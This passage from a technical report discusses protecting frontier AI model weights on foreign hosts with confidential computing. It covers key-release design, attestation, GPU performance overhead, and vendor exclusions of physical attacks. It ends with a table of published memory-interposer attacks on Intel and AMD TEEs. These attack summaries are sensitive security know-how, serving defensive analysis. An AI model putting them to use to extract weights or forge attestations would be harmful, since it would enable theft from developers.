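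Request 2 could well be made in good faith, but the policy doesn't take motive into account, and any change to the number of virtual processor cores alters the launch measurement. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists this change among those that should lead to a refusal, along with a different disk image, a GPU outside confidential mode and an expired certificate. NVIDIA recommends testing such cases with a harmless sample key. The tests are worth running because a policy with a missing condition gives the same results as a correct one as long as every machine meets all the conditions.

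A strict policy therefore prevents the host's staff from patching the image or changing a launch setting on their own. The developer has to approve the new measurement before the machine restarts, or the model stays offline. Approving a second image in advance for emergencies is better than loosening the policy temporarily, which a developer might be tempted to do under pressure to restore a large service.

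### Where to run the key service

Anyone who can change the policy can approve their own machine and obtain the key, and may only need to add a hash to the reference values to do so. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which one program supplies the reference values, another evaluates the evidence and a third releases the key, so the developer has to protect all three. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put a key service.

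The host's own cloud is the most convenient place to keep the key, because large cloud companies sell key services that already check attestation and the developer only has to write the policy. But a thief who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights. The cloud company could decrypt them without the account, since it runs the key service and has physical access to the machines. A developer that encrypts its weights because it distrusts the host should therefore not store the key there.

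If the developer runs the service on its own machines, the host cannot edit the policy. But the developer then has the difficult job of protecting the keys, exposing the service to an outside network and correctly checking reports from several chip makers. A mistake in any of these could release the weight key to an impostor. The service also has to be available whenever a server abroad restarts. The host could stop the model from loading by cutting the connection, but this would not reveal the weights.

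The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE that runs the model, so that the key never leaves the TEE and there is no outside connection to attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively mandating this arrangement. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service may have to keep the key in encrypted memory and run continuously. A more serious problem with a foreign host is that the key, the policy and the weights all depend on the same hardware in the host's building. One successful attack on the TEE would yield all three, and the developer would have no separate service at home to refuse the next request.

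For weights hosted abroad, the developer's own machines look like the best place to run the key service. The developer could also put the service in a TEE at home, so that a single dishonest employee could not copy the wrapping key. This would keep the policy out of the host's reach, but it would not meet RAND's requirement as Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret it, because the service would still send the weight key to the inference TEE.

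The key service can stay offline most of the time, wherever it runs, because a server needs the weight key only when it loads the model, which may happen rarely. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer connect the service only when it expects a key request, and log every use. A request at any other time would then fail.

### When the approved software leaks

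Even a perfect attestation shows only which software the machine loaded. If that software leaks the weights, the service will still release the key, because the software's hash is on the approved list. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code among the dangers that its design does not cover. The start-up measurements also stay the same if an attacker later uses a bug to take control of the inference server.

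A host has good opportunities to find and exploit such a bug. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the image contains no secrets and is normally unencrypted, so the host can search it for bugs for as long as it likes. The host also carries all of the TEE's network traffic, so it can send malformed replies that might be mishandled by the programs inside that look up addresses or contact the key service. It could also sign up as an ordinary customer and send malformed requests to the model. An attacker who gained control of the software this way could read the decrypted weights and send them out.

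A smaller image has fewer bugs to find. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the model needs. They also want the program to be a general-purpose loader that works with many models, so that a careful audit stays useful for a long time. NVIDIA's guide restricts the image to a short list of components and disables remote login. A large model still needs the Linux kernel, NVIDIA's GPU libraries and usually a framework such as PyTorch, which together contain far more code than one team can check closely. Parts of CUDA are also closed source, which rules out a complete source audit. Frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to keep making their inference software faster, so they will probably change it more often than Pattern Labs and Anthropic hope.

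An old version of the image can remain a risk after the developer replaces it. Suppose the developer finds a serious bug in version 1 and approves version 2. The host may still have a copy of version 1, and if its hash remains on the approved list, the host can start it, let it receive the weight key and then exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is another name for a TEE). The remedy is to remove the old hash as soon as the servers can move to the new version.

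Auditing the source code also doesn't show that the running program was built from it. An attacker who controls the build machine can add code that appears nowhere in the source. A reproducible build can expose this, because two teams can build the image separately from the same source and check that their hashes match. The comparison only works if compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging the final image all give identical results every time. This takes considerable effort, because even a timestamp can change the hash. Where this is impossible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source.

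Reproducible builds do not catch a malicious library that both teams downloaded, or a malicious compiler that both used. The paper cites a 2016 conference talk on Intel's SGX, in which researchers showed that build tools came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough control of the network could have replaced them. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping its own checked copies of tools and libraries, and building the image at home, on machines that it guards about as closely as the weights.

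### Who controls what

NVIDIA's reference architecture is meant for developers that want to sell a proprietary model without giving the customer a readable copy. It divides the work among several parties, and a foreign host would be the platform operator.

| Party | Controls | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the developer) | Weights, image and key-release policy | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or operational logs |
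| Platform operator (the host) | Servers, firmware updates, network and launch of the virtual machine | Readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Enterprise data owner (the customer) | Which data enters the service, and what it may log | Readable weights or model keys |
| Confidential-computing software provider | Attestation and measurement tools | Production keys, unless it also runs the key service |
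| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier and key service | Administration of the host or virtual machine |

The arrangement depends heavily on who releases the key, because NVIDIA's design does not protect against a compromised administrator of the key service. In NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the model provider runs the verifier, the reference values and the key service, or contracts someone else to do so. But in the step-by-step procedure, the model provider loads its keys and policy into a key-management system on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version that uses products from the security company Fortanix, which customers can use as an online service or run themselves. In both cases the model provider is supposed to control the policy for the model's keys.

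Controlling the key service's policy does less to protect the weights if the host has the machine that enforces it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, if anyone but the developer runs the key service and only software enforces its policy, that party could use the service to decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's diagram of responsibilities may suit a bank that wants a model in its own data centre and would face a ruinous lawsuit for stealing it. If a foreign state backs the host, the developer should insist on keeping the key service outside the host's buildings.

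Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic describe a design with fewer parties. The host owns the server and runs the programs outside the TEE, including a loader that starts the sealed program and a relay that is the sealed program's only link to the outside. The developer encrypts the model before sending it and, in the safer versions, controls the key service. Users can also demand an attestation and send their data only to a program they recognise. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a similar check, in which both the model's provider and its user have to be satisfied before the provider's key goes to the TEE.

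The two designs differ on who may read the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the developer and the host to own the sealed program's code jointly, or to publish it. NVIDIA's view is that the parties can usually agree on signed software, measurements, network paths and logging rules without reading each other's code, though sensitive deployments may still need a source review or an outside audit. NVIDIA's approach is adequate for protecting the weights, since the developer builds the image and has no reason to steal its own model, but it gives users less assurance about their data. A foreign government that buys access to a model for its ministries may therefore ask to read the inference code, and the developer would have to decide whether that code is worth keeping secret.

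## Can a frontier model be served this way, and who does it?

Two sets of tests published in 2026 found that confidential mode slows large models on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs by a few per cent, as long as the developer sets up the software properly. If it halved a server's speed, a developer would need twice as many GPUs to serve the same customers, and few would pay for that. Both sets of tests cover only a single server, and the evidence for whole racks is still mostly NVIDIA's own claims.

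### The cost on a single server

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server with confidential computing on and then off. The server had eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors with TDX, and they kept the disks and model files identical. Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably gains from a low overhead figure, but they published their bad results along with the good ones.

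The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 6 billion of them for each token. The server handled 32 requests at a time, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. Confidential mode cut the median output from 2,586 to 2,493 tokens per second in one session of repeated runs, and from 2,582 to 2,510 in another.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports results for a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on a server with the newer B300 GPUs. The company advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but its table shows output losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, so the advertised figure describes one of the better cases. In the table below, the two rows for Qwen3.5-397B are NVIDIA's and the others come from Asad and Grunseid.

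| Model | Hardware and workload | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s, 2,048-token answers | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Four B200s, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server, 1,024-token prompts | 2.0% to 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | B300 server, 8,192-token prompts | 1.0% to 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | One B200, patched software | Median 1.2% over ten workloads, worst 6.5% |
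| Qwen3-8B | One B200, unpatched software | 34% to 39% |

When Asad and Grunseid ran Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on one GPU, confidential computing increased the average wait for the first token by 2% to 10%, or at most 64 milliseconds.

Neither set of tests went beyond 397 billion parameters, and the largest frontier models are several times that size. But eight B200s, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory, could hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with over 400 gigabytes left for working data.

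### Where the time goes

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. The slowdowns Asad and Grunseid measured all arise when data or commands travel between chips. They write that the weights are also encrypted in GPU memory, which contradicts Jain and colleagues' account, but they did not test this, and their own list of encrypted channels omits GPU memory.

The CPU starts each piece of work by sending the GPU a command. Without protection, this takes 3.45 millionths of a second (microseconds). With it, the command crosses an encrypted channel and takes 15.7, about 12 more. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each step can need many commands, so the extra time per step is roughly

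number of commands × 12 microseconds.

In a test with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands per step. The protection added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5, which cut output by a third. A larger model does more arithmetic in each step, so the same delay matters less. If a step took 50 milliseconds, the delay would lengthen it by under 5%.

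Software can remove most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of commands once, as a "CUDA graph", and launching it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this on an artificial workload of 181 commands per step. Confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent the commands one by one, but only 4% longer when it launched the recording. Real serving programs usually record the work in pieces, so some of the delay remains. The older Hopper GPUs had a similar bottleneck, which Gu and colleagues traced to the encrypted session and the firewall.

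The worst figures in the table have another cause. After each step, the GPU sends the new token back to the CPU. Normally it starts the next step during the copy, but confidential mode makes it wait for the copy to finish. With unmodified SGLang, another common serving program, the GPU was busy only 57% of the time, compared with 74% without confidential mode. Handing the copying to a separate worker fixes this and accounts for most of the difference between the last two rows.

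In June 2026 that change was not yet standard in the main serving programs. A developer may be able to get any model running in a protected environment without changing code, as NVIDIA advertises, but it could then lose a third of its capacity and wrongly blame the hardware.

Software cannot remove the slowdown caused by encrypting NVLink, the connection between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 11% to 18% for direct transfers, depending on which part of the GPU did the copying. They put the loss at about 10% for operations in which several GPUs combine their results, but the bandwidths they report imply a loss of 13% to 16%. Small messages took about four times as long.

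How much of this affects the user depends on how the developer divides the model among GPUs. In tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs must combine their results before the next layer can start. Traffic between them is heaviest while the model processes the prompt, because it handles all the prompt's tokens together. A long answer spreads that overhead over many more tokens, so the loss fell from 14.4% with 256-token answers to low single digits with 2,048. A service that gives one-line answers would therefore lose more performance to protection than one that writes long reports.

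The alternative is to place whole experts on different GPUs and avoid slicing the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it. Asad and Grunseid compared the two arrangements under less favourable settings. As prompts grew from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% on MiniMax-M2.7, with sliced attention layers, but fell from 11.1% to 1.9% on Qwen3.5-397B, with unsliced ones. The models also differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the opposite trends fit the explanation. Using fewer GPUs also helps. Four B200s produced 94% as much text as eight, with half the loss from encryption.

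Training involves much more traffic between GPUs than serving does. On models of 41 and 43 billion parameters, confidential computing made each training step on eight GPUs take 11% to 13% longer with the usual number format, and 24% longer with a more compact one. A developer that retrains its model on a foreign site should expect a larger slowdown from protection than one that only serves it there.

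### Loading the weights

Confidential computing slows loading much more than serving, because all the weights have to cross the encrypted PCIe connection. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second to each GPU in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. They did not explain the difference between the two protected tests. The encryption software limits the speed because it uses only one processor core at a time for each GPU. Adding threads made loading slower.

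Suppose a developer loads one terabyte of weights onto eight GPUs, so that each receives 125 gigabytes. If all eight load at once and the disks can keep up, the final transfer takes

- 125 ÷ 51.6 ≈ 2.4 seconds without protection,
- 125 ÷ 10 = 12.5 seconds at the faster protected rate,
- 125 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 36 seconds at the slower one.

Half a minute matters little for a server that loads its model once and runs it for weeks. It is a nuisance for a service that often swaps models, and a serious problem for one that keeps some of its weights in main memory and fetches them as needed. Many small transfers are even slower, because each one needs a few microseconds of preparation whatever its size. Blocks of four kilobytes moved at only 0.13 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the confidential virtual machine takes, so the full delay after a restart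 would be longer.

### From one server to many racks

NVIDIA says Blackwell's confidential mode covers up to eight GPUs in one server, with encrypted NVLink between them. This confirms what Gu and colleagues expected in 2025. Eight GPUs are enough for a trillion-parameter model, but a developer may need a bigger protected unit to serve a larger model or handle many long conversations at once.

Vera Rubin NVL72 protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one unit, according to VentureBeat. With 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU, the rack holds about 20 terabytes, enough for a model of several trillion parameters at two bytes each. NVIDIA presented it in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported that partners would begin to offer it in the second half of the year. NVIDIA promises that the rack will perform nearly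 as well as it would without encryption, but its product page gives no measurements. The results from eight GPUs suggest that the performance loss will depend mainly on how many GPUs share each layer, so a developer that spread every layer across all 72 might lose much more than 3%.

In January, NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell racks appeared to lack confidential computing. NVIDIA extended support to them on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the same announcement, it introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which gives the developer a whole dedicated server and lets it manage the software itself. NVIDIA aims this at frontier model developers that want to use other companies' data centres, as they would when hosting weights abroad.

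Bare metal removes the host's hypervisor, which would be the host's easiest way to read memory, but the host still has physical possession of the server. Sina's report mentions hardware isolation, attestation and access control, but not whether the Grace CPU encrypts its main memory. A developer who is offered a Grace Blackwell rack should ask what protects the weights as they pass through the CPU.

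Joining several servers or racks is harder. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but Blackwell's confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU, crossing the slow encrypted PCIe path at both ends. Asad and Grunseid warn that this complicates a common arrangement in which some machines read prompts and others write the answers, because the two groups must exchange large amounts of working data. They did not measure the effect on performance. They expect TDISP, the protocol for attaching devices directly to confidential virtual machines, to restore the faster route once both the GPU and the network card support it.

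This limit matters less for serving than it might seem, because a big service runs many copies of a model, and each copy can stay inside one server or rack. Google, for example, plans clusters of up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs on one site, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). At 72 GPUs per rack, that is more than 1,100 racks. If each rack ran its own copy of the model, the developer would have to attest each one separately and supply it with keys.

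Some things stay outside the protected boundary at any scale. An AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's design for confidential data centres lists application bugs, attacks on availability, and the security of outside networks and storage. The host can also count and time the encrypted messages that pass through its network. The developer has to encrypt anything that leaves the boundary, such as logs or saved conversations, with keys the host does not hold. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, encrypts the traffic on its own backbone. This protects customers from wiretappers but not from CoreWeave, which operates the encryption.

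### Who uses it, and against whom

Apple runs the best-known service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, which it built to protect users. The service handles requests that are too demanding for a customer's own device, and Apple designed it so that even its own staff should be unable to read them. In June 2026 NVIDIA announced that its confidential computing would help to expand the service. This shows that a very large company is willing to rely on the GPU mode for its customers' privacy. It is little evidence about protecting weights, since the service mainly promises to protect users' data.

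Google's Gemini is a closer example of a frontier model hosted in someone else's building. Google Distributed Cloud lets customers run Gemini on their own premises, and in April 2026 Google was offering a preview on Blackwell GPUs. IT-Online reports that confidential computing keeps prompts and fine-tuning data from infrastructure operators, but doesn't mention the weights. In an earlier announcement, from April 2025, NVIDIA said that model owners could also guard against unauthorised access and tampering. Sachin Gupta, the Google Cloud manager quoted in that announcement, mentioned only the benefits to customers. Google probably does use the technology to protect the weights as well, since it has an obvious interest in keeping customers from copying Gemini, but a developer looking for a precedent would want Google to confirm this.

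Two other arrangements are explicitly meant to protect weights. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect both proprietary weights and customers' data on Dell's systems. It also says that Deepgram, which makes voice models, works with Fortanix to keep its weights encrypted while in use on the premises of regulated businesses. In both cases the customer may hold the hardware, as a foreign host would. But a bank or a hospital has much less reason than a state to spend months attacking a server, and a voice model is much less valuable to steal than a frontier language model.

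Cloud companies are preparing to offer the same protection against themselves. Sina reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to its Model Vault service, and that Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale are among the cloud providers that support NVIDIA's technology. CoreWeave intends to offer it on eight-GPU Rubin servers due in the last quarter of 2026, starting with selected bare-metal machines. Its customers would keep their own encryption keys and could demand attestation before releasing them. Most of this is still planned, and a developer cannot tell from the announcements how well the protection would withstand an operator that tried to break it.

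### OpenAI and Anthropic

The evidence on the two best-known developers is thin. In April 2026 NVIDIA reported that OpenAI was running some of its most demanding inference, including for ChatGPT, on Grace Blackwell racks in Google's cloud. NVIDIA did not say whether this work used confidential mode. Since NVIDIA extended support to those racks only in October, OpenAI was probably not using the mode there in April. OpenAI may be able to use it soon, because Google is adding support to its A4X Max machines, according to Sina, and these are one of the two types that OpenAI uses.

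Anthropic helped write the 2025 design paper on confidential inference and has publicly argued for protecting weights this way, but the paper does not report that Anthropic runs Claude on the design. NVIDIA's product page features Apple and SpaceXAI but does not mention OpenAI or Anthropic in its text. A supplier would normally advertise such customers, though an AI company might well forbid it to reveal how the weights are guarded. Neither company is therefore a proven example of a developer that protects its strongest model this way at a foreign site.

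## Which attacks do the chip makers leave out of their guarantees?

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA design their confidential computing products to resist a host that controls all the software on a server. They promise much less against a host that attacks the hardware. In October 2025 a team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported TEE.fail, an attack that used an interposer (a device placed between a processor and its memory) to compromise encrypted data on Intel and AMD servers. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, since "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel said the same day, in an announcement titled *TEE.fail* (2025), that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement".

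### What each company excludes

In its 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD excluded attacks on the memory connection of a running machine. It called these attacks very complex and said they would need considerable local access and resources. AMD's memory encryption should, however, defeat a thief who removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere.

That exclusion was narrower than AMD's 2025 reply suggests. The reply cites a table in the white paper that lists only two physical attacks: reading the memory chips offline and corrupting memory while the virtual machine runs. The TEE.fail interposer did neither, as Intel describes it as passive, meaning that it only read the encrypted traffic. A buyer who read the table before 2025 could reasonably have thought that the guarantee covered this kind of attack.

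Asad and colleagues give a longer list of exclusions for SEV-SNP, including voltage glitching (briefly disturbing the power supply so that the chip makes a mistake) and opening the chip package. They describe the exclusions as part of the architecture, so buyers should not expect AMD to remove them in a future version.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) puts "basic physical attacks" within the scope of confidential mode and "sophisticated physical attacks" outside it. The paper does not define either term, but it states as a goal that interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory, the main memory attached to the CPU, cannot leak data or code. NVIDIA can meet the PCIe part of this goal because its GPUs encrypt PCIe traffic. The DDR part depends on Intel and AMD, which provide the encryption of main memory but exclude this kind of attack from their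 guarantees, so a developer should not rely on protection against DDR interposers.

The distinction between basic and sophisticated attacks goes back at least to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). NVIDIA drops it in its reference architecture for proprietary models, the document closest to the situation of a developer with weights abroad. The *Trust & Threat Model* there lists "side channels, or physical attack" among the things the design does not protect against.

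A side channel reveals a secret indirectly, for example through the time an operation takes or the parts of the processor's cache that it uses. AMD largely relies on programmers to write sensitive code that does not leak in this way. It also offers no protection against fingerprinting, in which the host identifies a running program by its memory accesses and performance. AMD reasoned that a customer's data is usually more sensitive than the identity of its software. This is less true of an AI developer, which may also want to hide its model's architecture and inference code.

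AMD and NVIDIA also exclude denial of service, which would cost the developer business but not its weights.

### What a listener on the memory bus can learn

Intel and AMD servers encrypt main memory deterministically, so the same value written to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program uses one address to record whether a connection is trusted, and writes to that address three times. The ciphertexts in this example are invented.

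| Write | Value | Ciphertext on the memory bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 9F 2C … |
| 2 | No | 41 D7 … |
| 3 | Yes | 9F 2C … |

If a program writes three encrypted yes-or-no values in turn to the same block of memory, and the third is the same as the first, someone who records the traffic on the memory bus can see that the two match without having the key. If they also know from the program's code that the first value is always "yes", they can read the other two. Intel (2026) explains in a technical paper on memory protection that an attacker can build a dictionary matching encrypted values to their contents for every 16-byte block of memory.

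It would be hard to read the weights this way. At one byte per weight, a block holds sixteen weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list, and their values do not change while the model is in use. Secret keys are more exposed, because a program that computes with a key may repeatedly write small values that depend on it. Intel acknowledges that attackers with an interposer can target SGX attestation keys. An attacker can use a stolen attestation key to sign false evidence, so a leak of a few dozen bytes may be enough to expose a terabyte of weights.

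The example also shows two protections that encryption does not provide. Integrity means that the processor detects if someone has altered the stored data. Freshness means that it always gets back the latest value. After the second write, an attacker who can alter memory could carry out a replay attack by putting back the ciphertext from the first. That ciphertext is valid for that address, so it decrypts to "yes", and the program continues to trust a connection that it had rejected.

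AMD promises that a confidential virtual machine will always read the value it last wrote or receive an error. The processor enforces this by checking a table of page owners when software tries to write to memory. A device on the memory bus bypasses the processor, and therefore this check.

### Why server chips gave up integrity and freshness

Intel once sold processors that protected memory against all of these attacks. Early SGX, which Intel first released on PC chips, kept counters that changed as the protected memory changed. The chip could not hold all the counters, so the processor stored most of them in ordinary memory and protected them with further counters, arranged in a tree. It kept the top of the tree on the chip, where an attacker on the memory bus could not reset it.

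The tree worked for small programs. Its overhead limited protected memory to between 128 and 256 megabytes, according to *SecScale* (2024), a design paper for a more secure server TEE. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel did not simply enlarge the tree for servers. Each new level multiplied the protected memory by eight, but it also took up memory and gave the processor more to fetch. Going from 256 megabytes to 512 gigabytes, a 2,048-fold increase, would have taken four more levels. The extra fetching already slowed programs that used a lot of protected memory.

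Intel therefore removed the tree and switched to AES-XTS, which encrypts memory using the key and the address but no counter. This left only a small delay on each memory access. According to Intel, server SGX could then protect 512 gigabytes per processor, or a terabyte on a two-processor machine. Johnson and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between performance and security.

Other connections in the same servers do use counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur call it "unacceptable" for repeated messages on PCIe to look identical, because an attacker could learn from the repetition, so NVIDIA changes one input to the encryption with every message. Intel planned similar protection for the link between two processors. Counters take little storage on a link, because messages arrive in order and each end needs to keep only a running count. A processor can read memory in any order, so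 it would need a separate count for every 64-byte block, the unit in which these processors move data. A terabyte contains about 16 billion of these blocks.

Intel later restored part of what it had removed. In its newer "cryptographic integrity" mode, the processor stores a short authentication tag with each 64-byte block of memory, in space that would otherwise hold error-correction data. The table below combines Johnson and colleagues' ratings for early SGX with the ratings Intel published in April 2026 for SGX and TDX on servers. All the ratings assume an attacker with physical access.

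| Protection | Early SGX | Server, basic mode | Server, cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Freshness | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" confidentiality means that the encryption holds only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, as when he steals the memory chips. In 2021 Johnson and colleagues still wrote "Yes" in that cell for server SGX, with an asterisk pointing to the same limitation. The new tag does not provide freshness. It depends on the data, the address and the key, but not on a count of writes, so an attacker who restores an old block with its old tag will pass the check.

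Intel puts "Yes" in every cell of the table that covers software attacks. Johnson and colleagues describe how server SGX protects against these attacks without the tree. The processor marks each protected block with one spare bit, returns a meaningless fixed value if ordinary software tries to read the block, and checks at start-up that no two protected addresses lead to the same place in memory.

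Intel's choice of larger memory over stronger physical protection is sensible for hosting AI models, because a confidential virtual machine limited to 256 megabytes could not load a frontier model. But it means the developer has to depend on whoever controls physical access to the servers.

### The operator as guard

The chip makers assume that their hardware will keep out hostile software and that the data centre's operator will keep out physical attackers. Intel's response to two earlier interposer attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, relied on this assumption. Intel told customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust, and added that an owner can show which machines it controls by identifying their certificates during attestation. This helps a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the bank learns that its data is in a guarded building and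 not on a stranger's machine. But a developer that does not trust its foreign host learns only that the server belongs to that host.

How safely the chip makers can assume that nobody will tamper with the hardware depends on the type of host. Guards and cameras make it hard for a curious administrator to open a server unnoticed by his employer, and a host that attacks only through software doesn't open the servers. In both cases, leaving physical attacks out of the guarantee adds little risk for the developer.

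Excluding physical attacks leaves a large gap in protection if the host is willing to open the servers, because the company responsible for guarding them is then the attacker. AMD excluded bus attacks partly because they require local access and resources. The host already has the access, and a host backed by a state can also get the resources. If the state seizes the site, it controls physical access itself.

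A developer abroad may not notice when its host moves from the second grade to the third, because the attestations would look the same. RAND describes how an attacker can gain financial or legal leverage over an organisation, for instance through an investment that looks innocent, and then use it to demand access. The organisation's leaders may also cooperate knowingly, and a state can threaten employees with prison. A company that sincerely promised to keep the servers closed could therefore come under pressure to open them.

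### RAND's condition for the two highest levels

RAND's conditions for using TEEs at SL4 and SL5, the security levels it sets for defending against state attackers, include protection against physical attack. Intel and AMD say they do not provide that protection for a running server. NVIDIA excludes the more sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantees, and those are the ones to expect from a state.

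The protection then has to come from the building's physical security. If the developer owns the site, or rents it from a company it trusts, a TEE in a well-guarded room could plausibly meet the condition. If the developer doesn't trust the host, it would need its own guards or hardware that resists tampering by its owner. Without either, it should not claim SL4 on the basis of confidential computing, even if its software and key-release policy have no flaws.

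RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a later guide, repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The chip makers' own documents contradict this claim. A government official who relied on this page could easily conclude that a TEE meets RAND's condition without further protection.

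### The chip makers' defence

Intel and AMD can fairly say that they never sold protection against a hostile owner with an interposer. AMD published its white paper in 2020 and Intel its comparison in 2021, years before TEE.fail. Asad and colleagues argue that the recent attacks confirm the companies were right to exclude physical attacks from the threat model. That is correct as a description of what the products were built to do, but it does not help a developer that needs protection against physical attacks.

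The products also block many of the easier ways to steal a model, such as reading the virtual machine's memory or copying unencrypted weights from a disk. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU's confidential mode disables its hardware debugging port and blocks every path to a customer's data from the server's management controller, a small separate computer through which technicians can run the machine remotely. Without these protections, one dishonest employee with a normal login might be able to steal the model, but now the host has to find a flaw in the software or firmware, or bring equipment and expertise to the server.

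The companies have also narrowed some of the gaps. On current AMD chips, a feature called ciphertext hiding can stop the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory, which keeps software from exploiting the repetition described above. AMD's firmware also now checks at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory, and records the check in the attestation. Asad and colleagues describe this as a direct response to attacks like BadRAM, which relied on such duplicate addresses.

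The marketing has been less careful than the technical documents. Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*, a presentation for AMD, recommended the technology for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted". AMD headed another slide "Untrusted Cloud Provider" and said that the customer trusts the provider for availability. Both descriptions are fair if the provider attacks only through software, but a developer choosing a foreign data centre could easily take them to cover physical attacks as well.

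Because these attacks are out of scope, the chip makers do not handle them through the usual process for fixing flaws. Intel said it would not give WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It suggests cryptographic integrity mode as added protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and a developer could insist on processors that have it. Neither Intel nor AMD has announced a firmware update to address passive listening, so a key-release policy cannot require a patched version.

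## What have researchers extracted from machines in their hands?

Researchers have taken secret keys from fully updated Intel servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. In September 2026 another team described how they used a $159 device to copy the memory of a confidential virtual machine in readable form. No public report describes anyone stealing a frontier model this way, but a host could do so in two ways. It could forge an attestation so that the developer's key-release service sends the weight key to an unprotected machine, or it could attack the machine that runs the model and recover the weights or the weight key from it.

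The table lists the main physical attacks published since 2020. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Chip maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-bus attack (2020) | Early Intel SGX | Physical, plus root access for some versions | Interposer and signal analyser, about $170,000 | The addresses a program used, and from them some of its data | None known |
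| Voltage glitching (2021) | AMD Secure Processor | Physical | Device that disturbs the power supply | Control of the processor's firmware | Out of scope |
| BadRAM (2024) | Mainly AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software and a memory module | Altered memory module | Access to protected memory | Firmware fix |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical | Passive interposer, about $1,000 | Attestation key | Out of scope |
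| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical | Active interposer, under $50 | Ability to read and change protected memory | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Passive interposer and analyser, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope, no fix planned |
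| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One short visit, plus control of the host's software | Active interposer, $159 | Readable memory and a false measurement on TDX | Out of scope |

### The attacks before TEE.fail

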